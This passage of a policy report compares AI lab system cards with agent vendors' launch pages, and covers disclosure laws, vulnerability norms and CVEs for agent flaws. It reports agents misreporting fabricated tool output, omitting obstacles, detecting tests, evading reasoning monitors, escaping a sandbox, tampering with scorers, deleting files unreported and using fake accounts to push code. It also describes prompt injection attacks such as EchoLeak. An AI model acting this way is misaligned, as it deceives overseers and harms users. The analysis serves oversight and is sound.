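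OpenAI also describes the agent's safeguards. In the tests, the agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction. When it is logged in to an email or bank account, it pauses if the user stops watching. At launch, OpenAI turned off the agent's memory to keep attackers from extracting data from it, and restricted what the agent's terminal could download. OpenAI reserved the right to revisit the pausing, the memory setting and the terminal limits, so a buyer who reads the card a year later can't assume they still apply.

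Much of the card covers dangerous capabilities. OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards, although the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls this classification a significant step.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the agent before release. On ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. When the agent couldn't run a biology design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. Partway through the testing, its behaviour seemed to change. It began answering after one short reasoning step, and its scores fell below o3's on some questions. Even a tester with early access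 may therefore not be testing the version that is released.

### Alignment tests in the GPT-6.2 Astra card

The critique *ChatGPT Agent* (2025) faulted OpenAI for not discussing misalignment in that card. Misalignment roughly means a model pursuing aims its developer and user didn't intend, and by autumn 2026 it had become a major topic in system cards.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to the announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, it more often failed to mention what had blocked its work, such as a missing file. For the invoice agent, this could mean paying a bill without telling the clerk that the purchase order was missing.

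The card also reports that the new model showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major cards, quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

### Cards and launch pages compared

The right-hand column below is a composite based on product and trust pages like those of HubSpot and Salesforce. Some vendors do better, such as Microsoft in its documentation for the Azure SRE Agent.

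| Item | ChatGPT agent card | Typical page from an agent company |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Test results on biology and hacking | Nothing, or a link to the model's supplier |
| Alignment | Nothing in 2025, but a major topic in later cards | Nothing |
| Prompt injection | Share of attacks resisted in four tests | A filter, with no failure rate |
| Approvals | Which actions need one, and how often the agent asked | A promise of human control, sometimes with the defaults |
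| Other safeguards | Limits on memory, downloads and unattended use | User roles and permissions |
| Outside testing | SecureBio's methods and findings, and unnamed security firms | A compliance certificate, sometimes the name of a testing firm |
| Adverse results | Several scores below the previous agent's | Nothing |

The comparison slightly favors the labs. Because a lab trains the model, it has to test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, and nobody expects this from a company that sells invoice software. But the rows on prompt injection, approvals and adverse results apply to any agent product, and a small company could fill them in.

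### What the cards do well

Labs repeat many of the same tests, so people outside the company can compare a new model's scores with earlier ones and see when it is worse. Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

Labs also disclose embarrassing facts that outsiders were unlikely to find. In August, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page companion to its system cards that covers the company's models as a group. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, picks out several admissions that Anthropic didn't have to make. One is that agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Another is that Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

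Some labs also correct their cards in public. OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication and logged the changes. It clarified which tests it had built after training the model and how one test related to a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI also added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The log lets readers see that the original card omitted this fairly basic limitation.

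### What a developer's own tests can miss

The developer chooses which tests to run, when to stop and which results to publish, so it can make a model look safer without falsifying anything. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes prompt injection results that OpenAI added to its GPT-5.6 card. Attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often. A lab could truthfully publish only the first result, but someone buying an agent that reads email would learn almost nothing from it.

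Outsiders can't check some claims at all. The critique *ChatGPT Agent* argues that the security standard in OpenAI's safety framework is so vague that a claim to have met it is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

Models may recognise tests and behave better in them. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its *Risk Report* and acknowledges that it may be more common than the company believes. While the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model pressured a real developer through fake accounts to get harmful code approved, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. Newer models behaved better in the same sort of test, but AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this came from improved training or from the models realising that they were being evaluated. If the models did realise, their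 better scores are weak evidence of how they will behave for customers.

This limitation affects agent companies less than labs in one respect. A startup can test its invoice agent on real invoices in a copy of a customer's setup, which probably looks much less like a test than a lab scenario does.

### Cards that came late or not at all

A system card published after launch cannot inform the first users. OpenAI released deep research, an agent that writes research reports, to Pro subscribers on 2 February 2025 but did not publish its system card until 25 February. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that it regarded the first release as experimental, but members of the public were already using the model.

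OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, telling TechCrunch that it wasn't a frontier model. Its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. In both cases, OpenAI decided which models needed their own card.

### Outside checks on the labs

Outside reviewers have begun to assess the labs' reports, but they assess hardly any agent companies' documents. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. It judged that the section on automated AI research didn't adequately support the conclusion that the risk was low. METR then reviewed the August report in two parts.

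The first part concerned misalignment. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

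The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a lab's public and private safety evidence. It doesn't show that agent companies' private documents are also worse than their public ones, but it gives buyers a reason not to assume that what a vendor withholds would be reassuring.

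The October review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed during the company's review.

METR got much more access for the second part, on AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time Anthropic used its power to redact. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still describe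 what was missing and publish its main conclusions, which were better informed than in the first part but harder for readers to check.

### The Gray Swan tracker

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that tests models from several developers in the same way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's 17 benchmarks. The cheating benchmark runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the agent's work or crossing a boundary to finish a task. One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. Customers of Replit and Anthropic have suffered similar accidents.

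| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but the order near the top is much less certain. Five runs of each of 25 scenarios would make 125 runs, so 0.8% would be a single run. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests, which is another reason to be cautious about its score.

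Models also rank differently depending on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, while attackers succeeded against one Nvidia model in 94.3% of cases, apparently within 15 attempts each. A startup building an agent that reads email from strangers might therefore reasonably choose a model that resists prompt injection well, even if it does worse on cheating.

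Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Labs use its benchmarks in their own documents too. For example, Anthropic reported in its June 2026 card that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection. These ties don't make the results wrong. The tracker's main advantage is that a developer can't leave its worst model out of the table, as it could in its own card.

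### What passes down to a product built on the model

The startup with the invoice agent might use a model with a detailed card and link to the card from its launch page. The card's results on dangerous knowledge would carry over fairly well to the agent, because it runs the same trained network. But even these results can change with the agent's tools. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent was better than o3 on tasks that needed several sources and about as capable on tasks that didn't.

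Much of what labs describe as safeguards applies only in their own products. According to the Mythos 5.1 card, safety instructions on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, improved the model's handling of harmful requests in testing. In its June card, Anthropic had similarly relied on updates to those instructions to deal with some child safety problems. A startup that uses the model through the programming interface writes its own instructions, so it may get the problem without the fix. OpenAI's remedy for GPT-6.2 Astra's unreported obstacles also consists of extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent. The invoice agent's harness would have no such instructions unless the startup wrote them.

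The same goes for ChatGPT agent's pause when the user looks away and its limits on memory and downloads, which are features of OpenAI's product. The startup may have turned memory on because customers dislike repeating themselves.

Prompt injection results transfer least well, as the fourfold gap HarnessRisk found between two harnesses suggests. A 1% attack success rate on a system card might be a good reason to choose that model over another, but it isn't evidence that the invoice agent's rate is anywhere near 1%. A launch page that implies otherwise is misleading.

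### Who has to publish

Several laws now require labs to disclose some of this information. Whether a law covers a company depends mostly on the company's revenue and on how much computation, measured in arithmetic operations, it used to train a model.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
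| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework. Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose models | All providers of such models, with the safety chapter for the most powerful, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ operations | Send a safety framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office. Publish summaries where necessary |

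The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The EU's code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act.

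California's law also requires a developer to publish its report before or when it releases a new frontier model. A three-week delay like Google's in 2025 would now probably break the law if the model was above the threshold.

Most agent startups are far below these limits. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. The startup with the invoice agent trains no model, so its training compute is zero. Revenue alone doesn't make a company a frontier developer under the California law. HubSpot earns several times the $500 million threshold, but it isn't a frontier developer because it runs Breeze on OpenAI's models.

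A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model rarely becomes a provider itself. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it normally does so only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

The laws also address a different kind of harm from a forged $400 invoice. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Labs that publish prompt injection rates for ordinary office tasks are therefore mostly doing more than California requires, and extending SB 53 in its current form to startups would not produce the numbers the wholesaler needs.

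Two European rules help further down the supply chain. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them about a model's capabilities and limits, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for software vendors more generally. But under the first rule, the startup receives this information and doesn't have to pass any of it on to the wholesaler.

Companies that must publish a framework write it themselves. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which encourages the company to keep its promises but also to promise less. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has accused Anthropic of creating a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with nothing binding on how it uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the accusation and the reply from Dario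 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who defends the framework as necessary for flexibility and points out that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Calvin's accusation and Amodei's point about SB 53 can both be true, since a company can want a strict law for the whole industry and still have its lawyers draft the narrowest document that satisfies it.

### The White House accord

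On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The commitments are voluntary, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

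The companies are thus due to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Auditors need a standard to audit against, so the first contracts may have to leave out their most important part. An audit of internal controls could also resemble a SOC 2 report, showing that a company follows its procedures but not how often its agents fail. The accord doesn't cover agent startups, although two of the six companies, Meta and OpenAI, launched consumer agents the month it was signed.

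### When a safety claim is deceptive

No American law requires the startup to publish a system card, but general consumer law applies to what it does publish. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably and matters to that customer's decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim when it makes the claim.

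The FTC has applied these rules to AI products. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was 53% accurate on general text in independent testing. In 2020 it settled with the video company Zoom, which had promised end-to-end encryption while holding keys that could give it access to customers' meetings. Falsely claiming that an agent never sees a user's password, or that no payment goes out without approval, would be similar to these cases. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential until they end in a complaint or settlement, so outsiders can't tell how many involve agent companies.

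A company that could face such a case has a reason to have its engineers check the launch page. If someone in marketing writes that the invoice agent "cannot pay a new supplier without approval", a careful lawyer will ask who tested that claim and on which version of the agent.

The same lawyer may suggest deleting the sentence. A vague assurance carries little legal risk, while a claim like "our agent blocks 98% of attacks" can be tested. Saying nothing is also fairly safe. An omission can be deceptive if it makes another statement misleading, but a company that never mentions prompt injection has made no claim about it. So the specific statements that buyers can use carry the most liability, and a vendor that fears it can publish just a compliance certificate and a few general promises.

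SB 53 avoids part of this problem for large labs. It requires them to publish, so they can't stay silent, and its ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The publishing requirement and the exemption don't apply to the startup.

A company can still lower its risk by reporting specific test results instead of making general claims. "Blocks 98% of attacks" is a promise about every future attack, and it stops being true as soon as attackers improve. "In June, 9 of 400 planted instructions caused a wrong payment in version 2.3 with default settings" describes a test the company ran. If the company reports the result accurately and doesn't present it as a guarantee, a new attack in July won't make it false.

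## Security disclosure norms and their measured effects

AI labs decide most of what goes into their system cards, and startups decide what goes on their launch pages. In computer security, outsiders can also publish flaws they find, with or without the vendor's consent. Researchers and vendors have developed rules for publishing flaws while giving attackers as little help as possible, and these rules are old enough that economists have measured some of their effects.

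### From a private report to a public advisory

Suppose a security researcher discovers that an emailed invoice can make the startup's agent change a supplier's bank details. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the case would go roughly like this:

1. The researcher sends the startup a private report with the steps to reproduce the attack.
2. The startup acknowledges the report and checks it. If it doesn't answer, the researcher can ask a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, to step in.
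3. The startup writes a fix and gets it to customers.
4. A deadline, often 90 days from the report, limits how long this can take. When it expires, the researcher may publish even if there is no fix.
5. The startup or the researcher publishes an advisory, which describes the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy.
6. The advisory gives the flaw's CVE number (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can be sure they mean the same flaw. Many large vendors assign the numbers for their own products.
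7. The vendor or someone else scores the flaw's severity from 0 to 10, using a common formula.

Scoring severity involves some judgement. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, fixed two critical flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. They scored the severity at 9.2, while the security firm watchTowr scored it at 10.0, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

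The deadline gives an outsider most of their power over the vendor. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made the 90-day limit well known. For more than a decade before that, Google's researchers had let vendors set the timing (Project Zero, 2019). Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Since adopting the limit, Google has extended the team's deadlines in only 10 of about 2,100 cases. If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details along with its assessment of the vendor's answer.

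The startup controls launch disclosure and usually describes the whole product in general terms, while a researcher's report is dated and describes one flaw that other people can reproduce. But researchers only report what they have looked for, so a product without advisories may be secure, or it may not have been tested.

### Whether publication speeds up fixes

The best-known study of whether disclosure speeds up patching is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). It combined records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a website that listed software flaws. It used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a vendor releases a patch at a given moment if it hasn't already done so. Publishing the flaw made that chance nearly two and a half times as high. For example, a vendor with a constant 1% chance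 of patching on any day would take 100 days on average, while one with a 2.5% chance would take 40.

Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and they took longer to patch flaws that CERT hadn't published. CERT's influence may have sped up patching, or CERT may have picked flaws that vendors would have fixed quickly anyway.

Flaws weren't made public at random, so the result depends on how well the model adjusts for differences between public and private flaws. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted how long flaws in the researchers' data from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched, and presented the curve as contradicting the belief that publicity speeds up patching. But the curve doesn't adjust for those differences. If the most dangerous flaws were kept private, vendors may have rushed to fix them without any publicity. The adjusted estimate is probably better evidence, though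 the effect isn't obvious from the raw data.

Project Zero's own figures are more recent and cover many more flaws, but they answer a narrower question.

| Period | Flaws | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed within 90 days plus a 14-day grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to February 2015 | 154 | 85% | No grace period yet |
| 2019 to 2021 | 346 | 85% | 95% |
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 85% | 97% |

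The first row comes from Google (2015) and the second from Schoen (2022), who works on the team. The percentages exclude flaws that vendors declined to fix, which were 14 of the 376 reported from 2019 to 2021.

Vendors meet the deadline most of the time. Every flaw in the table had a deadline, so the figures don't show how fast vendors would have been without one. The earlier figure of "over six months" suggests a large improvement, but software companies changed in many other ways over that decade. Project Zero gives two more direct examples. One vendor became 40% faster over seven years at responding to reports about the same product, and another doubled how often it released security updates. These examples are encouraging, but Project Zero chose them, so they may not be typical.

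Schoen also reports that the average fix took 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 and 52 days for those reported in 2021. About two thirds of that drop comes from a mixed group of around forty vendors, whose average fell from 63 days to 29. Schoen notes that the group may have included different companies each year. Apple's average fell only from 71 days to 64 and Microsoft's from 85 to 76, while Google's own rose from 49 to 53.

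A deadline can also shift effort from one flaw to another without increasing the total. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. If the startup has four engineers and a researcher threatens to publish in 90 days, they will probably work on that researcher's flaw first, even if a customer has privately reported a worse one. The flaws in the table would then give too favorable a picture of the product as a whole.

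### Breach notification laws

Data breach laws require companies to disclose incidents, so they are closer to a rule that companies must report when an agent has paid a fraudster. By the end of 2009, 45 American states required companies to tell people when their personal data had been lost or stolen. The states adopted these laws in different years, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

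In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They compared the change in identity theft in a state after it passed a disclosure law with the change over the same period in states without one. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

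The effect is modest and applies only to identity theft caused by breaches. Breaches caused at most 35% of the identity thefts whose source was known, so if the same share held for all cases, the laws prevented about 2% of identity theft overall. The estimated reduction also changed between drafts of the study, from 2% in an early draft, according to Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, to 5.7% in a later one.

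The complaint data may understate the law's benefit. Someone who gets a letter about a breach may check their bank account, find an old fraud and report it, which adds to the complaint count and makes the law look less effective.

Romanosky and colleagues describe two ways the laws could work. People who learn of a breach can cancel cards or freeze their credit, and companies may improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending the letters. Only the second would be a change in company conduct, and the 6.1% figure doesn't distinguish between them.

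Fear of losing customers is one reason a company might change, and Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested whether customers leave after a breach in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*. In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that criminals had been stealing card data from Home Depot, an American home improvement chain. The company later put the number of stolen cards at 56 million. The researchers obtained 20 weeks of debit card sales for 302 of its stores from a large bank. They reasoned that angry customers could easily leave the 188 stores with a Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles, but would mostly have to stay with the other 114. Sales at the two groups of stores didn't diverge after the news.

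This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because the standard error is large enough that sales at the exposed stores could have fallen by about 16% or risen by 19% relative to the others. The estimate for store visits is tighter, ranging from 5% fewer to 7% more. The study therefore makes a large loss of customers unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. Companies also risk other costs. Home Depot warned investors about lawsuits and repairs but didn't mention lost customers.

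How well a notification law works seems to depend a lot on its details. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes later research by Aniket Kesari of New York University, who compared states by what their laws required. Simply requiring companies to notify consumers had small effects, while requiring them to notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that made companies report even low-risk breaches increased identity theft reports by 4%. One possible explanation is that people who get too many notices stop reading them, an objection that Romanosky and colleagues also discuss.

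If the same holds for agents, a private report to a regulator could do more good than an announcement that customers ignore, and requiring companies to announce every misdirected email could do harm. But Kesari's result comes from one study of a different problem, and private reports would presumably have no such effect if the regulator never acted on them.

### What attackers learn

An advisory gives attackers the same information as customers. Project Zero has long argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers. Its reports usually cover one part of a longer attack, and anyone able to build the rest could probably find another flaw to start from. The team also says that attackers reuse the details it publishes about as often when a vendor has missed the deadline for a fix as when a patch is already out, but it is defending its own policy.

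A fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers, who compare the old and new code to see what changed. In Schoen's data on three open-source web browsers, the corrected code was public for an average of 37 days before users received it. For WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari, the average was 61 days.

AI has made this gap more dangerous. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) writes for Project Zero that it is now reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch appears. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

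The PHP flaws of October 2026 are the clearest recent case. Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that details leaked one day before the scheduled patches. OffSeq, which runs decoy servers to record attacks, saw the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix. But Amazon had recorded an attempt four days before the patches, too early to have come from the leak, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Either an attacker had found a flaw independently or someone had passed on the details in private.

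Accounts differ on what happened after the patches. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, describes "mass activity" soon after their release. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports successful attacks only on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers. Both can be right if most of the activity consisted of scans and failed attempts. OffSeq counted just nine source addresses in 48 hours, but its decoys could record only attempts because nobody could have broken into them.

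Releasing a patch didn't protect everyone at once. InfoQ reports that website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked. Many servers also ran outdated versions.

Researchers are responding with shorter deadlines. Project Zero used to give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, then wait 30 more before publishing details. Since 13 November 2026 it has published after 90 days regardless, and the limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that, from January 2027, the limit for flaws the company reports to others will fall from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic argues that when one model can find a flaw, another increasingly can too, so keeping it secret for three months no longer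 protects anyone.

Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose users while companies were still learning to work faster, and that some companies would give up on a deadline they had no hope of meeting. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process built on people and trust. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI drew a five-stage plan from the PHP case. The plan lets software maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

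Those who set disclosure deadlines also don't always enforce them. Anthropic admits that it has delayed disclosing some serious flaws past its existing 90-day limit, and it is giving the affected projects another 30 days.

### Flaws without a clean fix

When an agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can update it for every customer at once, which is one big advantage over PHP. In most other respects, agents fit these rules badly.

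The hardest problem is that prompt injection often has no complete patch, unlike a web server flaw that a programmer can fix by correcting the line of code that lets an intruder in. When a startup learns that a planted instruction fools its agent, it can add a filter or retrain a classifier, but similar wording may still work, and even the original may work occasionally.

Suppose the fix reduces the success rate of the researcher's forged invoice from 20% to 2%. If the researcher tries it 20 more times, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the researcher will probably conclude that the startup has solved the problem. A criminal who sends the same invoice to 10,000 customers would still succeed about 200 times. A useful report on an agent therefore has to give the number of attempts and successes before and after the fix, along with the agent's version and settings.

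It also becomes harder to tell when a vendor has met a deadline. Project Zero had this problem before agents, especially with code that vendors never release to the public, and often needed several messages to agree with a vendor on whether a flaw was fixed. Under the new policy, the publication date no longer depends on that agreement. This rule would suit agents fairly well, since nobody would have to decide whether a flaw is fixed if the attack still works 2% of the time. The drawback is that the researcher would publish an attack that still sometimes works.

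Responsibility is also unclear. In the invoice case, the lab's model followed the planted instruction, the startup's harness let an email trigger a change of bank details, and the wholesaler had raised the payment limit. Each of the three could reasonably refer the researcher to another. The quickest fix is usually in the harness, which could require a person to confirm new bank details whatever the model does.

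Vendors also disagree about which problems count as vulnerabilities. In 2025 the security company FireTail showed that text invisible to a human reader could carry instructions to Google's Gemini. Google classed this as social engineering, meaning a trick played on the user, rather than a security flaw. Under Project Zero's rules, a researcher who received that answer could publish at once.

### CVE numbers for agent products

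Some flaws in agent products receive CVE numbers. Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract data from Copilot by sending an email, and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. It assigned the number even though it had fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. Other vendors of hosted software often don't assign a number in that situation, so a search of the CVE list will miss some flaws in hosted agents.

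The disclosure system handles flaws well when companies can fix them in the harness, as two cases from coding agents show. In CVE-2025-53773, planted text could make GitHub Copilot edit a settings file so that Copilot stopped asking the user for approval. In CVE-2025-54135, planted text could make the Cursor editor create a configuration file that ran an attacker's commands. Both companies changed the harness so that the agent needs permission to write to such files, which did not require making the model immune to planted text.

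Once an attack has got past the model, these flaws look like ordinary software flaws, with an affected version, a corrected version and a test that gives the same result each time. A finding such as "this model follows planted instructions 3% of the time" has none of these. CVE numbers will therefore tend to cover the harness mistakes that vendors can correct and leave out the underlying weakness in the model that makes those mistakes dangerous. Like incident counts, CVE counts are a poor way to rank vendors.

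### A reporting system for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposes a disclosure system designed for general-purpose AI. According to a summary by Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight First Amendment Institute, the paper argues that many people who find flaws in AI systems don't report them, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem.

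Someone who tests a hosted agent may break its terms of service, and the company could close their account or sue. Longpre and colleagues therefore want developers to offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. They also call for standard reports and for a central body to pass each report to all the companies it affects.

The central body would be particularly useful for agents. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the thirty products in their index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. An attack that works on one of these models may work on dozens of products, and a lone researcher has no practical way to find and contact every startup that uses the model.

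A collection of working attacks, many without a full fix, would attract thieves. The lab's promise not to sue wouldn't bind the startup, so anyone testing the invoice agent would need permission from both, and probably from the wholesaler if the test involves real accounts. A startup might also worry that fraudsters would pose as researchers, though agreed rules, such as using only test accounts, would help to tell them apart.

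Bug bounties like Meta's for Muse already offer some of this, but each company decides what its programme covers. Twelve of the thirty products in the index had no public bounty or disclosure programme, so a researcher wouldn't know where to send a report.

### The EU's reporting duty

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a remedy becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, and within a month for a severe incident.

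These reports go to national security teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency through a shared platform, which opened on the day the reporting duty began, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users, but the public won't see the full reports. Kesari's findings suggest that the reports may still be useful.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty leaves out many of the problems that matter for agents. Like the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, it would not have covered EchoLeak. If an agent deletes a customer's files during an ordinary task, there is no attacker, so the vendor would have to report it only if it counted as a severe security incident, which is debatable. The Act's remaining rules, including a duty to have a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, apply from December 2027, according to NCSC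 Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

Whether the Act covers an agent depends largely on how the vendor delivers it. The law applies to hardware and software products sold in the EU and, as Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline* notes, to "remote data processing solutions". The Act defines these as processing on distant servers that the manufacturer designed, or had designed, and that the product needs to work. The Act therefore covers a commercial coding agent that customers install on their computers, and a phone app together with the vendor's servers behind it. Free software that nobody sells commercially is mostly exempt.

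The Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover a service that customers use only through a web browser, although other EU security rules may apply to its provider. Many enterprise agents work this way. If the startup sells its invoice agent purely as a website, it probably has no duty under the Act to report a successful attack. If it adds a phone app for approving payments, the Act probably covers the app and the startup's servers that support it, even though the agent hasn't changed.

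## Theory and laboratory experiments on voluntary disclosure

Few laws require agent companies to publish how often their products fail. In economic theory, they might do so anyway, because a company with a safe agent gains by proving it, and buyers should therefore become suspicious of any company that offers no proof. If this worked fully, market pressure alone would fill most of the blanks in the AI Agent Index.

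### How silence unravels

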